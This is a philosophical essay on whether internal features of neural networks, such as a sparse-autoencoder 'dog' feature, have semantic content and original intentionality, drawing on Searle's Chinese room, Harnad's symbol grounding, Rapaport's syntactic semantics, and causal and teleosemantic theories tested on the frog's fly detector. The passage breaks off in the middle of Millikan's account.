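# Whether a neural model that has concepts has semantic content and intentionality

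## The question and the terms it uses

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, rather than of being done on purpose. A belief about dogs has it, as do a wish for a dog and a spoken sentence about one, but a pebble does not. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the image behind it is of a mind aimed at its objects like a bow at a target. The philosopher Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomena do. Artificial neural networks are physical systems, and researchers have found states inside them that respond to dogs, places or dates much as one would expect thoughts about those things to. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether these states are about anything or only seem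 so to the people who study them.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) describe such a state in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They took a model that handles both pictures and text and broke its internal activity down into more than a hundred thousand components, which they call features. Feature 602 becomes active for pictures of dogs in settings such as boats and living rooms, and for the words "puppy" and "dog", so it correlates with dogs. Muddy prints on a kitchen floor also correlate with dogs, but the floor has no thoughts about dogs. What more would it take for feature 602 to be about dogs?

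Other features give some reason for caution about the label "dog feature". Feature 47247 responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to descriptions of Pomeranians and to pictures of city skylines. Among the features that respond to both pictures and words, the two matched at all in only 32 to 37 per cent, depending on the layer of the network. Two further AI models produced the descriptions. One described the picture regions and the other summed up what the examples had in common, so "dog" is initially an interpreter's label for the feature.

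### What the state physically is

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s the weights and $b$ a constant. The outputs of a layer form a vector, which here means a list of numbers. Three units with outputs 0.2, 1.4 and 0 give the vector (0.2, 1.4, 0), a point in three-dimensional space. Real layers have thousands of units, so their activity patterns are points in a space of thousands of dimensions.

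A feature, in the simplest case, is a direction in that space, and the feature is active to the extent that the current vector reaches along it. To find such directions, Liao and her or his colleagues' field uses

 a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_Nd_N$$

The $d$'s are the directions, and the $z$'s measure how strongly each one is present. Liao and colleagues use a list with 32 times as many entries as $x$ has numbers, and at most 256 of the $z$'s are nonzero at once. Feature 602 is one entry on such a list.

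The weights come from training. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a task. They run an example through the network, compute the loss, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. Then they repeat this over millions or billions of examples. For a language model the task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, so that "To be or not to" should make "be" probable. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and human rankings.

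No one reserves a direction for dogs. Any dog-related directions in a network are by-products of lowering the loss. It doesn't follow that the network only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

### Content, vehicle, referent, concept

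The semantic content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (Morgan and Piccinini, 2017) gives the example of the belief that Elvis is dead, whose content makes it true if Elvis is dead and false otherwise. A desire also has content, which determines what would fulfil it.

The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or of activity in a network. The term is useful because we can discuss a vehicle before deciding what content it carries, if any. The referent is the thing in the world that a word or state is about. Some contents have no referent, as when people think about tree spirits. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a basic constraint on any theory of representation is that it must allow for such thoughts.

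A concept is a reusable mental representation of a kind, thing or property. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, and can use either again in other thoughts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it, such as typical examples, images and facts. That information can be badly wrong without changing what the concept is about. For example, if someone believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, the belief is false but still about arthritis.

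"Representation" has a less settled meaning, since engineers use it freely for any internal encoding of data. In the loosest usage that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and usability*, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Feature 602 then represents dogs without further argument. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that usage in engineering but object to moving from it to claims about what a model's states are really about. Specialists have not settled how much the two usages differ. The papers that Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium* range from a defence of intrinsic content in language models to the view that "representation" in AI is a fundamentally different notion from the one in cognitive science.

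### Original and derived intentionality

A book has no mind, and its sentences are about things only because of the minds of its author and readers. Tim Crane sets out this standard view in *Intentionality* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. The percent sign also gets its meaning this way, and would mean something else under a different convention.

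Ava's belief that the dog is outside, by contrast, seems to be about the dog without anyone having to read her brain state or agree on a convention for it. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness "original", or sometimes "intrinsic" or "underived". Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived aboutness because, he argues, the supposedly original kind is itself a product of natural selection.

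The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature as a matter of physical law, whether or not anyone is looking. Fred Dretske, who built a theory of content on the notion of information, held that such a device already has some degree of intentionality. This intentionality is limited in two ways. First, if air pressure also varied by physical law with temperature, the mercury would indicate pressure just as well as temperature, and nothing in the thermometer would make it indicate one rather than the other. Second, this kind of indication cannot be false. If a manufacturer prints the numerals five degrees too high, the reading is wrong, but only by a standard that people brought to the instrument.

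Feature 602 has at least what the mercury has. The open question is whether "dog" is like the numerals.

### The argument and its missing premise

One natural argument for content in neural networks goes beyond correlation. It runs as follows.

1. The system has concepts, which it employs in sorting, inference and the forming of new combinations.
2. The system can simulate the referents of those concepts: it can generate, internally, a model of how a dog looks or behaves when no dog is present.
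3. Therefore the system's states have content of their own.

Each premise can be read in a way that assumes the conclusion. If a concept is by definition a representation that refers to things, premise 1 already grants that the states have content. To avoid circularity, premise 1 has to be read as a claim about what the states do, namely that they sort inputs, recombine, and feed into further steps. Experimenters can check that claim, but it leaves open whether a state could do all of this without being about anything.

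The phrase "simulate a dog" needs the same care. An observer can establish that the system produces patterns that match the look and movement of dogs, but a match does not determine what the patterns refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she had the right causal part in producing it. Resemblance is also symmetric, so a dog resembles its portrait, but the dog does not represent the portrait.

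A similar gap appears when researchers compare whole networks. Some have found that the internal geometries of large models become more alike as the models improve, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between two models cannot by itself establish what either one represents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models may share a geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

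It is also unclear how much simulation has to do with having concepts. Some psychologists hold that a concept is a simulation in the brain's sensory and motor systems, which would closely link the two premises. As evidence against the strong form of this view, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites patients who lack the usual motor abilities and motor activity for a concept such as "hammer" but can still name pictures of objects and say what they are for.

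So the argument needs a further premise, roughly that a state playing these roles and also meeting some condition C has content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A theory of content explains what makes a state have the content it has, and the rival theories amount to different proposals for C. Some of them imply that sorting and simulating contribute nothing to content unless some other condition is also met.

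### Three questions that people run together

Whether a network's internal states have content is a different question from whether the words it prints have meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) addresses the second question. People also ask whether the system understands anything, or is conscious.

Whether a model's output is meaningful, whether its internal states have content, and whether it understands anything are separate questions. A printing press produces meaningful sentences although nothing inside it is about their subject, so meaningful output does not require internal states with content. Morgan and Piccinini argue that even mindless systems such as plants have representations in a clear sense. If they are right, a network could have states with content without understanding anything.

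Consciousness is harder to separate from intentionality. Most philosophers of mind treat the two as separate problems, and Morgan and Piccinini set consciousness aside for that reason. But they also note a long tradition that holds that intentionality depends on conscious experience. Anyone in that tradition will want to know whether the network is conscious before saying whether feature 602 is about dogs.

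The question about internal states has two parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what the state represents. Someone might be satisfied that feature 602 represents something but be unsure whether it represents dogs, pictures of dogs, or a pattern in how people write about dogs.

### Conditions and rival theories

Millière and Buckner set out two conditions on which theories that try to explain content in natural terms, without presupposing it, have largely converged. The information condition requires that a state reliably vary with what it represents. The use condition requires that the system rely on that information in its later processing or action. If feature 602 meets the use condition, suppressing it should change how the model processes or responds to dogs in a way that fits the supposed content.

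A state can meet the information condition and no other. Baker and colleagues point out that experimenters can sometimes decode information from a brain or network even when that information has no effect on what the system does.

A third requirement for representation is that error be possible, so a state that could never be wrong about dogs would not represent them. Carrying information about something does not by itself make error possible. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

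The main theories give different accounts of what would make feature 602 about dogs:

- Causal and informational theories look to the right kind of causal or lawlike connection between dogs and the feature.
- Teleosemantics looks to function: selection or learning must have given the feature the job of indicating dogs or guiding action towards them.
- Structural correspondence theories look for a match between the feature's relations to other internal states and the relations of dogs to other things.
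- Conceptual role semantics looks to the feature's connections with other concepts, with perception and with action.
- Theories of phenomenal intentionality look to conscious experience as the source of aboutness.
- Interpretivism asks whether treating the system as having thoughts about dogs is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. If two interpretations do equally well, interpretivists hold that no deeper fact decides between them.

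## Searle's Chinese room, with and without a robot body

One simple proposal for the missing condition is that a system's states have content if the system runs the right program. The philosopher John Searle tried to refute this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. His example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions because it stored general information about restaurants, which the group called a script.

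### The room and the argument

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is alone in a locked room.

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response.

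The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols Searle hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually his answers are so good that nobody outside can tell them from a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those. With the Chinese, he does what a computer does and understands nothing. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either.

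The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites a 2001 complaint that a program able to converse like the one in Searle's room was science fiction. That complaint no longer applies, because language models now converse fluently in Chinese.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in numbered form:

1. Computer programs are syntactic: they specify operations on symbols by the symbols' form alone.
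2. Human minds have semantic content.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle concludes only that running a program is not enough for thinking. He believes machines can think, because he takes brains to be machines, and he leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of other materials.

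The room is meant to support the premise about syntax, but the story is about whether a man understands some symbols, and the premise is about whether the symbols have content. Someone can copy out a Finnish sentence without understanding it, and the sentence still means something. Some early critics made a similar point about the Chinese characters in the room. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that the characters have only derived intentionality, which depends on the Chinese speakers outside, and that his argument concerns the original kind. That answers the critics, but the man's ignorance still shows only that he gets no content from the symbols, which leaves open whether some state of the system has content.

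### The systems reply

Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know which symbol refers to hamburgers. Searle also objects that one can describe a stomach as taking in and processing information, so the systems reply could imply that stomachs understand.

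However, it is doubtful that we can infer from the man's lack of understanding that the system lacks it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's example that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch cricket balls, although the person catching one may be unable to solve them. David Cole adds that if we asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, expressing different memories and opinions, while giving answers in Chinese that denied any knowledge of Korean. Cole argues that any understanding here would belong to someone other than the man, so we can't find out about it by asking him.

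Cole's argument removes Searle's evidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but it gives little evidence that anything there does. A novelist can also write two characters with incompatible memories without creating two minds. The stomach objection is weaker than it looks, though. Ned Block and David Chalmers point out that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps on other inputs. A stomach would not produce a different Chinese answer if we changed the question.

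### The robot reply

Other critics accepted that the isolated room understands nothing. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up.

Searle notes that giving the program a robot body already concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He keeps matching shapes by the rules, and he thinks neither he nor the robot has any of the relevant intentional states.

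According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had tested only one causal connection, which runs through a man in the robot's head. Even if that connection is the wrong kind, another kind might work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

It also isn't clear why the man's ignorance of the camera should matter. Suppose a symbol reliably occurs when a hamburger is in front of the robot, and makes the arm reach for the hamburger. The symbol then meets the information condition and the use condition, whether or not the man knows it. A neuron in the visual system doesn't know that its input comes from an eye either. Searle's rejoinder works only if content has to be available to whoever carries out the steps, and most causal theorists deny that. But if they are right, the robot's symbols have content partly because of the camera and the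 arm, so the program alone still isn't enough to give them content.

### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program worked with sentence-like symbols. Critics imagined a program that instead simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. They argued that if we deny that this machine understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does.

Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. Just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, the simulation copies the formal pattern of neuron firings without the brain's causal power to produce intentional states.

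The best answer is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron, which Searle operates by radio according to a program. Each replacement affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so Otto talks and acts as before. Anyone who thinks his thoughts lose their content has to explain when this happens and why he never notices.

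Otto's case makes it hard to believe that neurons have to be biological. It is weaker evidence that a program is enough, because Otto keeps his eyes, his hands and his past, including his experience of eating hamburgers. A simulated brain in a sealed room may have none of these. Searle needs to explain which of the brain's causal powers matter, since an artificial mind presumably doesn't need all of them. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, give the example of a brain's power to smell bad when rotting.

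### Is the syntax premise a logical truth?

Churchland and Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they reject his claim to know that syntax can never suffice for semantics. Classical AI researchers were betting that it could, if the symbol processing had the right structure and the right connections to inputs and outputs. Assuming they were wrong begs the question, so the Churchlands want research to settle the matter.

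They illustrate this with an argument that someone might have made against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

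To support the claim about forces, the objector imagines a man waving a magnet in a dark room, which stays dark. But Maxwell was right, and the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. The man waves it too slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, for anyone to see them. The Churchlands think Searle likewise mistakes what he can imagine for what is possible.

Searle replies that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas symbols as such can only bring about the next step of the program. He regards the syntax premise as a logical truth. To argue for it, he imagines that he gets bored in the room and treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window treats them as stock-market predictions. He concludes that nothing about the symbols themselves makes the Chinese interpretation correct and the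 other two wrong.

Searle is right about symbols in the abstract, but a running program is also a physical process with causes and effects. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts: recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe doesn't suffice for making a cake. The parody fails because following a recipe can produce something crumbly even though the recipe itself isn't. Similarly, the definition of "syntax" doesn't settle whether the physical process of running a program can have content.

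Searle anticipates this move and replies that if the physics of the machine matters, defenders of strong AI have given up their claim that only the program does. An intermediate position is that the machine's causal organisation matters but its material doesn't. Two machines made of different materials can share a causal organisation, meaning that corresponding states would cause corresponding states in both. The chess example is a problem even for this view, because a causal organisation might fit more than one subject matter, and something else would have to determine which one the states are about.

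### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, found none of the attempted refutations of Searle convincing, but he too thought the central question was empirical. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

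Learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be very hard, because looking up a symbol only gives you more symbols to look up. But people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, with the help of a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary would be impossible, because the definitions never lead to anything but more symbols. He adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, but he doesn't argue separately for this claim. The claim matters more now than it did in 1990, because a language model trained only on text is in roughly the same position as this first-language learner.

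Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. He describes three kinds of representation:

- **Iconic representations** are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are.
- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things one might confuse with them, such as mules and donkeys. The system mostly has to learn these features, and it attaches the name "horse" to the result.
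- **Symbolic representations** combine the names. If "horse" and "stripes" already have sensory categories behind them, the system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes". Someone who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

Harnad suggests that a neural network could do the second of these. It would receive sensory patterns with feedback about their names, and adjust its weights until it found the features that distinguish them. Feature 602, which responds both to pictures of dogs and to the word "dog", seems like the sort of thing he had in mind.

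But Harnad doesn't claim that such a feature would have meaning by itself. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a named category is only part of what he calls "an inert taxonomy". The names also have to combine systematically into descriptions, and the system has to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Even then, he says, the model may not have captured subjective meaning.

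Searle could object that pixel values are just more squiggles. Harnad's best answer is that pixel values, unlike words, are not arbitrary. The word "horse" could have named anything, but the pattern a horse produces on a retina depends on the horse's shape. This helps with the chess problem, because a symbol tied to horses through the senses is no longer equally open to every interpretation.

But a connection to horses doesn't explain how the detector could be wrong. If it also responds to cows on dark nights, it could be mistaking the cows for horses, or correctly detecting things that are either horses or cows in the dark. In Harnad's scheme, feedback about names supplies the standard of correctness. If that feedback comes from people who already use "horse" for horses, the system's standard may be derived from theirs.

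### Rapaport's internal referents

Harnad looks for meaning in links between symbols and the world. In *Yes, She Was!* (2010), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argues that links between symbols are enough for meaning, as long as some of the symbols stand in for things. His theory, which he calls syntactic semantics, has three parts.

The first claim is that a thinker never has direct access to a tree, only to an internal representative of it. In a person this is a pattern of neuron firings, and in a computer it might be a node in a data structure. Words have internal representatives too, so the symbol for the word "tree" and the symbol for the tree are both inside the thinker.

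Next, Rapaport defines syntax as the study of relations among the members of one set, and semantics as the study of relations between two sets, such as words and their meanings. Let $W$ be the thinker's internal symbols for words and $C$ the internal symbols for what the words mean. A relation $R$ that pairs words with meanings is semantic, because it runs between two sets:

$$R \subseteq W \times C$$

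Now put all the symbols into a single set, $S = W \cup C$. The same pairs are also relations among members of $S$:

$$R \subseteq S \times S$$

By Rapaport's definition, $R$ is now syntactic as well, though we have changed only how we group the symbols. A computer can therefore do semantics by manipulating its internal symbols syntactically.

The last part of the argument is that we understand one set of symbols by interpreting it in terms of another that we already understand. To avoid an infinite regress, we must understand some set in terms of itself, by knowing how its symbols relate to one another. Rapaport calls this syntactic understanding.

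Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. At a well house, she felt water on one hand while her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Rapaport says she connected an internal symbol for the word with an internal symbol for the water. Jason Ford objects that Searle has no chance to do this in his room, because he gets only Chinese characters. Rapaport replies that the room should have sensory input, as in the robot reply, and that this input need not arrive as Chinese text. A computer might encode the word "car" as letters and an actual car as an array of pixels. A link between the two would be semantic, even though both are patterns of 0s and 1s.

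Ford also insisted that the sensory experience has to be meaningful before any program operates on it. Rapaport asks what could make it meaningful. If its relation to other meaningful states does, the regress starts again and can end only in symbols that the thinker understands syntactically. Neal Jahren objected that understanding language means taking signs to stand for something in the world. Rapaport agrees that we take them that way, but says that we always do so through additional internal symbols. He thinks that humans have no better access than computers do to meanings outside the head.

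This is a good reply to Searle's claim that people have something that computers must lack. If human understanding consists of links between patterns of neuron firings, it is hard to see why links between patterns in a computer couldn't amount to understanding too. The reply is less successful as an explanation of content. The link between the word "water" and an internal symbol for water explains what the word means to the thinker only if that symbol is already about water, and the reply doesn't explain what makes it so.

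Rapaport could answer that a symbol's relations to other internal symbols determine what it is about. Searle could then ask why the whole network is about water, trees and cars and not about some other subject with the same pattern of relations. If a thinker links the name "Judy" to an internal image that fits both Judy and her twin Trudy, the link doesn't determine which twin the image is of. The image's history might determine that, as with the photograph. Rapaport grants that external objects presumably cause our internal concepts, but if those causes help to determine content, internal relations are only part of the explanation.

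The claim about access also doesn't show that content is internal. Even if Ava can think about her dog only by means of states in her head, it doesn't follow that those states are about the dog only because of how they relate to one another. A causal theorist can accept that Ava can't step outside her head to check the causal connection between the dog and her thought, and still hold that this connection gives the thought its content.

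In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), Vincent Müller turns this difficulty into a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, their meaning must have been there before the computing started. If it computes over meaningless ones, it lacks the attention, interest or desire to refer that it would need to give them meaning. The first half of the dilemma applies to Rapaport if his theory starts with internal representatives that are already about things. The second half is easier to resist, because it assumes that a symbol can acquire meaning only through processes that already have it. Causal theorists and teleosemanticists reject that assumption, but their own accounts of how symbols acquire meaning rely on more than computation.

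### Does a neural network escape the room?

Schank's group wrote its program by hand, whereas a neural network gets its weights from training. Searle thinks this makes no difference. A network performs many computations in parallel, but a machine that works one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can. He also imagines a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who act as the units and connections in a network. Together they produce correct Chinese answers, but none of them knows any Chinese, and Searle sees no way for the whole hall to learn what the words mean.

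Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the brain does. They also question the scale of the example. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with an average of more than $10^3$ connections each, so a faithful copy would need at least $10^{14}$ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect such a system to think if someone did assemble it. They add that Searle's argument doesn't apply to networks, because a network transforms vectors and doesn't manipulate symbols according to rules about their structure.

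Searle's argument still applies to a network despite that last point. With enough time and paper, a person could calculate the activity of feature 602 by hand without learning that it has anything to do with dogs. If the Chinese room shows that Schank's program lacks content, then by the same reasoning a network's arithmetic lacks it too.

But the person with the paper would do the same sums whether the weights came from training on pictures of dogs or from a random number generator that happened to produce them. A causal theorist or a teleosemanticist can agree with Searle that the sums aren't enough for content, and still hold that feature 602 is about dogs because dogs, or pictures of them, helped shape it. Searle would reject this view, since he ties content to the causal powers of brains and ultimately to consciousness, but his thought experiments don't refute it. Even in the robot,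 where he adds a connection to the world, his evidence that nothing has changed is that the man inside doesn't notice the difference.

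## The frog's fly detector and its accidental duplicate

Causal theorists and teleosemanticists agree that a state's links with the world help determine what it is about, but disagree about which links matter. They often test their theories on the small network of neurons in a frog's visual system that helps it catch flies. Many theorists think this network's states have content, even though frogs have no language and can eat without anyone interpreting those states.

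### What the cells respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described recording the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Each frog lay still, facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, and the researchers used magnets to move objects across its surface. Earlier experimenters had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that this was misleading, so they planned to also use things a frog would eat or flee from.

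Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. Three respond, respectively, to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. The fourth kind, the convexity detectors, respond when a small dark object moves into view, and they keep responding if it stops there. They don't respond to changes in the overall lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, these fibres didn't respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

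However, a frog will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, such as a dangled bit of meat or a rolling pellet. It will also starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

Because the frogs lay still, the recordings show what makes the fibres fire but not how the firing leads to a snap. Philosophers usually simplify by supposing that small dark moving things cause the visual system to produce a single state, $R$, which makes the frog snap. $R$ then meets both the information condition and the use condition. But is $R$ about flies, food, or just small dark moving things? And is $R$ wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet?

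### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, R represents whatever causes it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that no one has ever endorsed this theory, but its failure explains why the serious theories are more complicated.

Suppose that R occurs 1,000 times in a frog's life. Flies cause 900 of these occurrences, bees cause 80 and pellets cause 20. It seems natural to say that the frog was wrong at least about the pellets. But pellets are among the causes of R, so the simple theory includes them in its content. R then means "fly or bee or pellet", and the number of correct occurrences is

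$$900 + 80 + 20 = 1000.$$

So the frog is never wrong. If a drifting seed triggers R tomorrow, the content becomes "fly or bee or pellet or seed", and the frog is right about the seed too. Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or").

If R means its most common cause, then 900 of its occurrences are correct and 100 are errors. But the same rule would make R mean "pellet" in a laboratory frog that saw 20 flies and 980 pellets, even if its brain worked in exactly the same way. It is also doubtful that flies are the most common cause in the first frog, because a small dark patch on its retina helped to cause R all 1,000 times. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. A theory has to explain why a state represents something in the world and not an earlier stage in the frog's visual processing.

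Another approach is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. This might help with a person who mistakes a fox for a dog in thick fog, but a frog snaps at pellets even in perfect light.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor's own solution, the asymmetric dependence theory, starts from the idea that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round. A fox at dusk can make Ava think "dog" only because dogs make her think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect on her, foxes would stop too. But if she learned to recognise foxes and they stopped making her think "dog", dogs would still do so.

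The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory in three conditions. R means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause R.
2. If anything else, Y, also causes R, then the link from Y to R depends on the link from X to R, and not vice versa.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, so that breaking the link from X to R would immediately break the link from Y to R.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so first, but this dependence is a fact about the dogs' past, and Fodor doesn't want to say that salivation means food.

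For the frog, these conditions don't yield "fly". Pellets trigger R because they look just like flies to the frog, so any change in the frog that stopped either one from triggering R would also stop the other. Jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade", raise the same difficulty.

"Small dark moving thing" is a better candidate for R's content, since flies and pellets trigger R only because they are small, dark and moving. The patch on the retina is a better candidate still. If small dark moving things began to look different, they would no longer trigger R, but the old kind of patch still would. The link from the things to R therefore depends on the link from the patch to R, and the theory seems to imply that R is about the frog's retina. If many different patches can trigger R, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, and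 then R has no content by these conditions. An experimenter could also trigger R with an electrode, whether or not flies triggered it.

The main difficulty is to explain why the dependence ever holds, for example why foxes would cause a certain chemical event in Ava's brain only because dogs do. Fodor can't give the obvious answer, that the event is a thought about dogs and Ava mistakes foxes for dogs, because he wants the dependence to explain what the thought is about. He also thought that his critics should consider only hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions, but *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this restriction.

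### Teleosemantics

According to the etiological theory of functions, a thing's function is the effect that led selection to preserve things of its type. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only pumping is their function, because hearts exist today partly as a result of ancestral hearts' pumping. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we call it defective.

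Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation in a similar way. If R has the function of corresponding to something, it can fail to do so, as a heart can fail to pump. The standard of correctness comes from the frog's ancestry and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so this would be original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes several versions of the theory, which differ on what R is supposed to correspond to.

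Dretske's version begins with indication. R indicates C if C is in fact present and, given certain background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels started ringing doorbells, a ringing bell would no longer indicate this. Like the mercury in a thermometer, R can't indicate something falsely. Dretske allows for error by saying that R represents C if R has the *function* of indicating C, since R can fail to perform its function.

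On the strict requirement, R indicates flies only if $P(\text{fly} \mid R) = 1$. If ancestral frogs encountered the same mixture of flies, bees and pellets, the probability was $900/1000 = 0.9$, so R never indicated flies. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that selection can't favour something for an effect it never has, so in that case it couldn't have favoured R for indicating flies. R could have indicated small dark moving things, but then it would also have indicated patches on the retina.

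Dretske discussed a similar problem in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. We could say that the bacteria misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment was, or that they correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that the magnets' function, as he had described it so far, doesn't determine which description is right.

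Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can always learn new signs of flies, its state cannot represent any fixed list of those signs. Barry Loewer objected that the list is finite because learning ends at death. The requirement would also deny definite content to innate perception, and some of the frog's wiring seems to be innate. When Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in several frogs and let it grow back, the fibres returned to their original regions and restored all four layers of endings in the brain. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

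### Food or small dark thing?

Ruth Millikan would find the content of R by looking at how the frog uses it. She distinguishes the producer of a representation, here the visual system, from its consumer, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.

1. Find what past snapping mechanisms did that helped to preserve mechanisms of this kind. They supplied frogs with food.
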